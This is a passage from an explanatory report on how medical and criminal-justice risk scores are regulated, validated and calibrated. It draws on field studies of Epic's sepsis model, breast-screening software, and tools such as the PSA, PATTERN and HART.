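- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, notice their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a statement of the measures used.

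None of the four articles mentions calibration or sets a figure for accuracy. Article 13 arguably still requires calibration data when a tool presents its output as a probability, since users cannot interpret "12%" correctly without them. A maker could answer that sensitivity and specificity at a recommended threshold are enough. Technical standards or a court may have to settle the question.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as policing and justice, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

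The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and requires manufacturers to state the limits of accuracy. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale, and scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The manufacturer decides how to express the accuracy of a risk score.

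In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also leave that choice to the manufacturer. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had more detailed duties to collect and assess data on devices in use, and these data could reveal scores that have drifted. In 2021, the British regulator helped the FDA and Health Canada write ten non-binding principles of good machine-learning practice. Two of them are to use data that represent the intended patients and to keep test data independent of the training data.

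### Rules for police, courts and prisons

The AI Act's high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending, or to evaluate the reliability of evidence. It also includes tools that help courts research and interpret facts and law. Since February 2025, the act has banned tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use a tool to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime.

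The US First Step Act of 2018 comes closer than most medical rules to requiring a calibration check, although it does not use the word "calibration". The attorney general must review the federal prison system's risk assessment every year. The review must include statistical validation and a comparison of reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" in different demographic groups. This comparison is the subgroup check described earlier, applied to categories instead of scores. It cannot show whether "high" is accurate as a probability, because the law assigns no probability to any of the four risk categories it requires.

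Pretrial risk tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released. California requires agencies that use these tools to validate them at least every three years. Validation must measure accuracy, reliability and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity, but the statute does not specify how. Idaho law requires public access to the data and documents used to build or validate a tool, and it lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. A defendant who reviews those calculations might still not know how many people with the same score reoffended.

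Courts can also require disclosure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing only if written warnings accompany the scores. One warning is that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. Another is that the tool needs continual monitoring and new norms as populations change.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same evidence would have to meet that standard when a witness gave it. The judge would ask whether the evidence rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A lawyer could argue that poor calibration is a sign of unreliability, but the proposed text sets no test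 for calibration.

Forensic science has the clearest technical definition of calibration. Forensic software often reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if, say, two samples come from the same person than if they come from different people. A ratio of 100 is well calibrated if it occurs 100 times as often in same-person comparisons as in different-person comparisons. *A guideline for the validation of likelihood ratio methods used for forensic evidence evaluation* (Meuwly, Ramos and Haraksim, 2017) lists calibration among the properties a laboratory should test, with the laboratory setting the limits for passing. The statutory code that has applied to forensic work in England and Wales since October 2023 likewise requires organisations to validate their methods against acceptance criteria suited to the intended use.

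| Rule or guidance | Calibration of scores | Limit on error | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | One of several suggested analyses | Maker proposes | Maker, sometimes hospital |
| US health-record rule | Not named; "validity" required | None | Not set |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 13–15 | Not named; "accuracy" required | None; level must be "appropriate" | Not set |
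| EU Medical Device Regulation | Not named for risk scores | Manufacturer states it | Not set |
| First Step Act | Not named; reoffending compared within categories | None | Four categories, without cutoffs |
| California pretrial law | Not named; "accuracy and reliability" required | None | Not set |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Not named | None | Not set |
| Forensic likelihood-ratio guideline | Named | Laboratory sets it | Not set |

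There are good reasons not to impose one limit on every tool. An error of five percentage points can change decisions near the treatment threshold but rarely matters far from it. A limit on the ECE would also penalise tests with few patients and could favour uninformative tools. But these reasons support setting limits near the relevant threshold, which makers can do only if they disclose calibration there.

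### What makers and researchers disclose

The available counts suggest that calibration often goes unreported. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined 71 studies of clinical prediction models in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression*. Of these, 64 (90%) reported the AUROC, but 56 (79%) did not address calibration. The studies all compared two kinds of model, so the share that omits calibration may differ elsewhere.

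*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 152 articles against an earlier reporting standard. The median article met 38.7% of the applicable items. Only nine articles (5.9%) fully reported the model's predictive performance.

The main public source of information about products on the market is the summary that the FDA publishes after its review. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the summaries of 1,012 devices on 17 items about the model and its data. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries gave no performance measure. Fewer than half could therefore have disclosed calibration, and probably far fewer did, since the measures that makers publish are usually sensitivity and specificity. Makers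 may have measured calibration, and the FDA may have seen the results, even when the summary omits them. But hospitals comparing products before they buy often don't have this information.

Two voluntary standards go further. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for articles about clinical prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should specify the measures and plots they used to assess performance (for example, calibration, discrimination and clinical utility) and describe any recalibration. They should also state whether the output is a probability or a classification, explain how they chose any threshold, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

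This checklist covers reporting, so a study can follow it perfectly and still report a badly calibrated model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps reviewers judge the research itself, with 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. The questions include whether the researchers used suitable performance measures, such as calibration. Reviewers use the answers to assess quality and risk of bias, but the tool sets no limit on calibration error.

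### Representative data and returning contributors

These texts repeatedly require that the data represent the people on whom the tool will be used and that the test data be independent of the training data. Both requirements are sensible, but together they can lead developers to train a tool on the patients it will serve and test it only on other patients.

Suppose a national programme screens 500,000 women every two years. A developer trains a model on earlier scans from 400,000 of them and tests it on the other 100,000, chosen at random. The test group matches the whole population in age, ethnicity, disease rate and scanning equipment, so it passes any ordinary check of representativeness. But in the next round, 80% of the women who return are women whose earlier scans trained the model, and the test group included none of them. Training on more women would make the training data more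 complete, but would also raise that percentage and shrink the test group.

FDA generally wants test data to come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This better tests whether a model works elsewhere. But if the maker also sells the tool to the hospitals that supplied the training data, the test cannot represent those hospitals' returning patients.

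Knolle and colleagues argue that regulators actively encourage overlap, and cite Article 10(4) of the AI Act. The article requires data sets to take account of the characteristics of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. This requirement is slightly weaker than they suggest, because data can reflect a setting without coming from the same individuals. For example, a developer could train a tool on data from women in one region and deploy it in a similar one. In practice, though, the easiest way to match a hospital's patients, scanners and record-keeping is to use that hospital's records, and local fine-tuning depends on them.

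The existing wording could already cover contributors. Article 10 of the AI Act requires test data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and in the screening example most of those people are contributors. Article 13 requires makers to disclose foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. FDA recommends that makers describe all known limitations and analyse relevant subgroups, including by "other relevant confounding factors". A maker who knew that its scores were wrong for contributors would struggle to justify omitting this. But FDA does not list contributor status among its subgroups, which include sex, age, race, disease severity and site. Nothing in the AI Act directs makers to test for it either, so a maker who never does so has no known limitation of this kind to report.

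These rules neither prohibit nor require a separate test of contributors, the people whose records are in the training data, but the demand for independence also makes such a test look like a mistake. The good machine-learning principles list the patient as a possible source of dependence between training and test sets, and FDA warns that leakage between the two makes true performance uncertain. A reviewer would rightly object if a developer mixed contributors' later records into the main test set. The developer could instead report contributors' results separately, next to the usual independent test and under a label that states the overlap.

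Regulators had little reason to ask about this before now, because Knolle and colleagues published their experiments on memorisation bias in September 2026, after all the rules and guidance described here. The experiments also simulated deployment instead of observing patients in care, so on that evidence alone it would be hard to justify requiring every maker to run a separate trial on contributors. Asking makers for the expected share of contributors among future patients would take much less work and would show where a separate test is worth running. That share is 80% in the screening example, but it would be close to zero for a tool trained at one hospital and sold only to others.

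The FDA recommends that the label list the sources and study sites of the development data. A hospital on that list knows that some of its patients may have contributed data, but not which ones, and the patients usually don't know either. According to Knolle and colleagues, training normally counts as a secondary use of health data and proceeds under broad consent or a waiver, so developers rarely tell people that a particular model used their records.

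US privacy law allows a hospital that removes identifiers from records to assign each one a code that lets the hospital itself re-identify the patient later, as long as the code is not derived from the patient's information and the hospital does not disclose the key. The hospital could therefore keep the list of contributors needed for separate testing. Using the list to keep contributors away from the tool would be harder to defend because, as Knolle and colleagues point out, once the training data cover most of a population, this would withhold the tool from most of the people it was built for.

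The same gap exists in criminal justice. The yearly review under the First Step Act compares demographic groups, and the validation under California's law covers gender, race and ethnicity. Neither law requires a separate result for people whose earlier cases were used to build the tool. Prison and court agencies could often calculate one because, unlike most hospitals, they hold identified records.

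## Field studies of medical tools

Regulators let makers choose what to measure and publish, so much of the public evidence on medical scores comes from hospitals that tested a tool on their own patients. Hospitals have repeatedly tested Epic's sepsis model this way. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

### Epic's sepsis model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model identified a third of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

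Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the Michigan researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while adding that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards can be accurate but too late to help. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers kept only the scores from before treatment.

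Results for version 1 varied widely between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, which means that almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one hospital. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

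The current model, version 2, has done better. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered four health systems that were already using its alerts. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham in Boston, so doctors never saw the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also ran it silently, at the Tufts hospitals in the same area, but did not adapt it to local records (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026).

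| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold tested | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 60% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 60% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 60% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2.9% | 0.89 | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts | 3.3% | 0.86 | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

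These AUROCs are respectable, but the scores don't work as probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, the ECE was between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the definition of sepsis. That is large given that at most 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. A tool that gave every patient the average risk would have had an ECE of about zero. Few patients reached the highest thresholds, and fewer than half of those who did had sepsis, so reading a score of 80 as an 80% risk would greatly overestimate the risk. The model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms are given little weight.

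The 60% in the table also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

Tuttle and colleagues show that a sepsis score's measured accuracy depends heavily on the unit of analysis. The usual method takes one score per hospital stay. For patients who develop sepsis, it is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every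 true one. A score of 25 or more therefore meant a 14.5% chance of sepsis when counted by stay and about 4% when counted by hour.

Dutta and colleagues found a smaller fall elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.84 over an eight-hour horizon, but they used a locally trained model and a different way of counting. The Tufts result may therefore be partly due to the unadapted model as well as the method. But a doctor who sees an alert needs to know the risk over the next few hours, which an analysis of whole stays cannot provide.

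### Software that answers only when confident

Germany's breast-screening programme uses software that shows labels and warnings instead of probabilities. Two radiologists read each mammogram. If the software's score is below a lower threshold, it labels the scan as normal. If the score is above an upper threshold and a radiologist has judged the scan to be normal, a function called the safety net displays a warning and marks the suspicious area. The software gives no verdict on scans that score between the two thresholds, and the radiologists read them as usual.

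The developers of this approach set both thresholds by counting errors on scans with known outcomes. To label no more than 3% of cancers as normal, for example, they sort the scores of the scans with cancer and place the lower threshold at the value that 3% of them fall below. For the safety net, they choose a value that only a small share of the scans without cancer exceed. Thresholds set this way do not require calibrated scores, but they do require the error rates to stay the same on future scans.

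The nationwide study of the software, known as PRAIM, is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It included 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Between July 2021 and February 2023 they screened 463,094 women, and the software supported the reading for 260,739 of them, according to *Application of ultrasound in combination with other methods in gynecological disease*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the main results:

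| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women when they used the software, without recalling more women. They chose when to use it, and although the researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, unknown ones could remain. Some of the extra cancers might also never have caused symptoms. The makers could update the software during the study, so the results describe a changing service rather than one fixed model, and its training data may have included earlier scans from some of the women. Detection rates reflect the combined work of the radiologists and the software, so they are not a test of the scores themselves.

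Thresholds based on past errors can fail when the scans change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's mammography software in the UK's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The software's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data had a different distribution, and they had to reset the threshold.

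### Why scores stop matching outcomes

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) attributes all such failures to differences between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The paper counts the same hospital at a later date as a new site. Several kinds of difference can produce the same wrong score but require different remedies.

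The simplest is a change in prevalence. Suppose a disease becomes rarer, but the patients who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. If the prevalence was π₀ in training and is now π₁, the correct score follows from

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Every patient's odds change by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC stay as they were.

The effect of prevalence on calibration can be large for rare conditions. Viz HCM is an FDA-authorised program that checks electrocardiograms for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle. About 1.5% of the patients in its development data had the condition, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram*. In the general population, the figure is about 0.2%. If a score of 50% were correct in the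 development data, adjusting for the lower prevalence would reduce it to about 12% in the general population.

A team at Mount Sinai in New York checked Viz HCM's scores against diagnoses in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The team ran the program on nearly 71,000 patients, reviewed the records of the 1,522 it flagged, and recalibrated the scores to match the confirmed cases. A cardiologist could then see an estimated probability instead of only an alert. But the correction applies to flagged patients in one health system, and because the team reviewed only those patients, it could not tell how many cases the program missed.

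*Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* reported a median score of 38.8% among patients who all had the disease. Only 41.2% of them scored above 50%, so a threshold of 50% would miss most of these cases. But the low scores do not show poor calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated tool would appear to underestimate risk in a group where everyone is ill.

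Case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital sees, strongly affects the AUROC and can change even if prevalence does not. At Mass General Brigham, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the sick ones, so the same model would have a lower AUROC at a hospital with fewer of them.

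Case mix affects calibration when the model omits a variable that affects the outcome. In the earlier subgroup example, a score of 0.2 was right on average only because 80% of the patients who received it belonged to the lower-risk group A. At a hospital where 80% of the patients with that score belonged to group B, the observed frequency would be 0.32.

Differences in how data are recorded are a separate problem, which can arise even when the patients are the same. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate-cancer model whose developers used data from a screening trial, where staff recorded any family history of the disease. In ordinary clinics, doctors tend to note it only when a close relative had an aggressive cancer. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than it did in the trial.

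### A kidney-disease model outside its home data

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) is a study in which several of these causes overlap. Eniolade built five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India, using 279 patients for training, 60 for recalibration and 61 for testing. He then applied the best-calibrated version of each to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

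| | Indian test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 61 | 97 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| ECE | 0.000–0.022 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Coverage of conformal sets (target 90%) | 80–98% | 21–25% |

Eniolade calls this a stress test rather than a formal validation, and says the collapse was to be expected. Kidney disease affected 62.5% of the Indian patients but 23.7% of the Boston patients. The Boston data also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so he filled them with typical values from the Indian training patients.

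The difference in prevalence cannot explain the whole result. It would turn a correct score of 90% into one of about 63%, and it would leave the AUROC unchanged. A tool that gave all 97 Boston patients a score of 100% would have an ECE of 0.76, and four of the five models had almost exactly that ECE. One of the four, a logistic regression, gave every patient the same answer and was right for 23.7% of them, which is the share who had kidney disease, so it had apparently labelled everyone as ill.

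The AUROC is also suspiciously low. Eniolade identified kidney disease in the Boston patients with a formula based on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and creatinine was also one of the model's inputs. A model that used creatinine properly should have ranked these patients well, so missing or mismatched inputs look like a bigger problem than prevalence. The experiment is weak evidence about how a carefully adapted kidney model would perform in Boston, but it shows that a near-zero ECE on 61 similar patients can give little assurance about performance on other patients.

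### Drift and cardiovascular risk

Drift, a change over time in any of these things, can be slow enough to miss in a short study. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the AUROC of Epic's model over about six months. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues put models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury into live use at three German hospitals (*Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, 2022). The average AUROC at discharge was 94.2%, compared with 94.8% on past records. AUROC measures discrimination, so neither result rules out a change in calibration.

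Cardiovascular risk equations have been around for decades, long enough for their calibration to drift. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a study in which the equations behind the 2013 US guideline overestimated risk in a more recent, multi-ethnic group of Americans. One proposed explanation is that salt and trans fat intake had changed since the original data were collected. A model based on data from 1989 to 2005 also overestimated cardiometabolic disease in Australians followed from 2004 to 2012. More people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs by then, which may have lowered their risk, but the Australian study also defined cardiovascular disease differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the overestimate came from drift.

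In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced new equations, called PREVENT, to replace the 2013 ones. They draw on more recent data, include kidney function and leave out race. They can predict heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes. Under the 2025 US blood-pressure guideline, doctors use PREVENT to decide which people with moderately raised pressure should start medication straight away. For those without cardiovascular disease, diabetes or kidney disease, the threshold is a ten-year risk of 7.5%. The previous guideline set the threshold at 10%, calculated with the older equations.

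The two percentages are not directly comparable, because only the new one includes heart failure. Doctors also cannot simply apply old thresholds to new equations. If a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke falls from 8% to 4%, a 7.5% threshold would now exclude that patient from treatment. That is the right result if the people who chose the threshold deliberately weighed benefit against harm. If they were instead deciding how many patients to treat, and knew the old scores were too high, the threshold needs to change too.

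### Whether to recalibrate before finding the cause

A hospital that finds its scores are too high can fit a correction within days. Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", their term for doing this without asking why the scores are wrong. One of their examples is the Framingham heart-disease model, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factors and disease rates with those of the new groups, but did not discuss what had caused the error.

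The cause of a calibration failure matters most to other hospitals. Suppose a cancer model from hospital A fails at hospital B because B's pathologists grade tumours differently. Most hospitals should keep the original model if A's grading method is more common, and use the recalibrated version if B's is. A hospital that knows the cause can choose between the two by checking how its own pathologists grade tumours, without collecting new outcomes. If B reports only that recalibration improved the fit, other hospitals can't tell which version to use.

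Many hospitals are also too small to do local testing. Swaminathan and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. A unit of that size would take years to collect the 200 events that the older rule of thumb recommends, and by then its patients or treatments might have changed.

The argument for routine local correction is that models often fail at hospitals where they were not trained. When Sun and colleagues applied each hospital's model to patients at the other two, the average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 86.3%. This supports training on local data, but it is only indirect evidence for recalibration, because recalibration would not have restored the models' ranking of patients. Lasko and colleagues note that adding a new hospital's data to the training set usually solves the problem there, but performance at a third hospital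 can again be close to random.

Some models also perform well at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* that Duke Health's Sepsis Watch had AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites in another health system. Moving a model to a new hospital is therefore a reason to test it, but the model may not need changing.

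Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration is often useful once someone has looked for the cause of the error, and that even a partial explanation helps. A hospital whose scores are twice as high as they should be cannot wait for a full explanation, but it can stop using the scores or apply a temporary correction while it investigates. Whether a correction works depends on the type of error. Changing the intercept works for a simple change in prevalence. It did not fix two dementia models that overestimated high risks and underestimated low ones, because the effects of factors such as body weight and cholesterol varied with age. If a laboratory is sending results in the wrong units, recalibration will hide the fault, and the corrected scores will be wrong once someone repairs it.

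### When treatment changes the outcome

Recalibration can harm patients if the scores look too high because doctors acted on them. Suppose 1,000 patients are correctly scored at a 20% risk without treatment, the treatment threshold is 15%, and treatment halves the risk. Doctors treat all of them, and 100 have the outcome instead of 200. The ratio of observed to expected events is 0.5, so the tool appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 10%, similar patients will fall below the threshold and go untreated, and 200 in every 1,000 will have the outcome again.

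The same problem can be present in the training data. Lasko and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from pneumonia in which asthma appeared to lower the risk. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. The model's predictions were reasonable for patients receiving that care, but its developers hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home, and for that purpose the predictions were dangerously wrong.

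A sepsis alert can also make the score look better than it is. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt both, and a patient with organ dysfunction from some other cause would then count as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, but they consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. The silent tests at Mass General Brigham and Tufts avoid any effect of version 2's alerts.

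Accurate predictions can even make care worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses this mathematically. One of its scenarios, summarised in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, concerns radiotherapy for patients with incurable cancer. Doctors withhold the treatment from patients whom a model predicts will die soon, to spare them the side effects. But the treatment works only on fast-growing tumours, and the patients with those tumours are the ones predicted to die soon.

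In a hypothetical example, doctors give radiotherapy to all 200 patients before they start using the model. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of surviving six months is at least 50%.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors before | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 80% | 80 | 80 |

The model is perfectly calibrated when doctors begin to use it. Its use leads to 20 additional deaths, yet its AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. The fast-growing group's survival no longer matches the predicted 40%, so a calibration check would detect a change. If the hospital responded by recalibrating that score to 20%, the model would be perfectly calibrated again, and doctors would have even more reason to withhold the treatment that works.

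Stable calibration is not necessarily reassuring. If the outcome is as common at every score after deployment as before, the tool has not changed average outcomes at any score. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, explains in the expert reaction that unchanged performance may mean a model is only reinforcing existing practice, while a drop may be a sign that it is helping patients. However, a tool could leave survival unchanged and still be valuable if it spared people unnecessary treatment.

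### What observational studies leave open

A silent test can show how well scores match outcomes under existing care, but not what would happen if doctors acted on the scores. Once a tool is in use, a study can measure outcomes under the new care, but there is no way to see from it what would have happened without the tool. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues tested whether Epic's version 2 saves lives.

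Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces a tool is not enough to show that the tool saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on Epic's model went live. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were more alert to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 cases and 20 deaths. If it now also records 50 mild cases it would previously have missed, with one death among them, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the tool has saved no one.

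A randomised trial avoids this by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the tool and counting outcomes the same way in both groups. Sweden's MASAI trial tested breast-screening software this way, using a different system from Germany's. Radiologists using the software found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and reading work was 44% lower with the software. The trial tested the software together with its thresholds and the radiologists who used it, so the results support that way of working but do not establish that the underlying scores are calibrated.

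## Field studies of criminal-justice and forensic tools

Courts, prisons and police forces have to rely on records of arrests and missed hearings, whereas a hospital can usually find out whether a patient had sepsis. The events in those records mostly happen while people are free. Criminal-justice tools also tend to report a category or a position on a short scale, so a field study first has to establish what each category means.

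### How points become categories

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) helps US judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows how the PSA turns a criminal record into a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court. The score is not a probability. A defendant with an earlier conviction gets one point, and one missed hearing in the past two years adds two, for a total of three points and a score of 4. A second missed hearing in that period would raise the total to five points and the score to 5.

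The PSA uses nine factors and also scores the chance of a new arrest and of a new violent arrest. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, courts should use a locally developed matrix to turn the scores into release conditions. In San Francisco, the courts, the sheriff and the district attorney were among those who wrote the matrix, according to Skog and Lacoe (2021), in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco*. A score of 4 could therefore lead to unconditional release in one county and supervision in another.

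The risk that corresponds to a score of 4 on the Public Safety Assessment can also vary. UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* explains that the original developers pooled about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, and that any single county may differ from the pool. *Public safety assessment* (2020), a study of 164,597 Kentucky records, found that the tool predicted about as well as others in the field, but that the link between the failure-to-appear score and missed hearings differed by race. Joy's *Retrospective Study for the Use of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment* (2023) found that the tool could not accurately predict any of its three outcomes in Vermont.

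PATTERN, the federal prison tool, has published outcome rates for each category. These are the three-year rates for people released in fiscal year 2019, both for any recidivism and for a new arrest for violence:

| Category | Men, any recidivism | Women, any recidivism | Men, violent | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
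| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

The categories put people in the right order, but "high" can mean a rate of 21% or 78%, depending on the scale. Most people in the "high" category for violence had no violent arrest in the three years.

The rates also come from the last assessment before release. The "high" category for general recidivism held 32.6% of men at their first assessment and 23.6% at their last, so the 77.5% rate does not apply to a man who has just arrived. The National Institute of Justice calculated the scores afterwards from old records, which tests the scoring rules, but prison staff may apply those rules differently. For example, the bureau counts someone on the waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as a participant, but the validation did not.

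GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit for Congress, still described this August 2024 revalidation as the latest. The newest published results for PATTERN therefore come from people who left prison in 2018 and 2019.

### HART and unequal errors

Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether a newly arrested suspect would, over the next two years, commit a serious offence such as robbery or wounding ("high"), only lesser offences ("moderate") or none ("low"). The force chose these categories by deciding which mistakes it most wanted to avoid. Suspects in the moderate category could qualify for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. HART consisted of 509 decision trees, each of which voted for a category.

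The force considered it worse to classify a future serious offender as low risk than to classify a harmless suspect as high risk, and the developers built that preference into the training. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, then compared the forecasts with what happened after 14,882 custody events in 2013:

| Forecast | Share of events | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
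|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.5% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 12.1% |
| Moderate | 51.0% | 9.6% | 63.8% | 26.6% |
| Low | 30.6% | 2.4% | 19.0% | 78.6% |

No serious offence followed two-thirds of the "high" forecasts. This is partly because the force preferred to avoid missing dangerous people, which requires the tool to flag more people who are not dangerous.

Urwin concludes that the force could be 98% sure of avoiding the worst error. That figure is correct for suspects with a "low" forecast, but 88% of all suspects, whatever their forecast, had no serious offence on record in the two years. HART also missed many of the people it was meant to find. Of the suspects who went on to a serious offence, it had put 53% in the high category, 41% in the moderate and 6% in the low. On the data used to build the tool, it had put 73% of such suspects in the high category.

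One suspect received 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, and HART reported only "low". The votes are not probabilities because HART's training favoured one kind of error over another, so there is no reason to read 115 votes out of 509 as a 23% risk.

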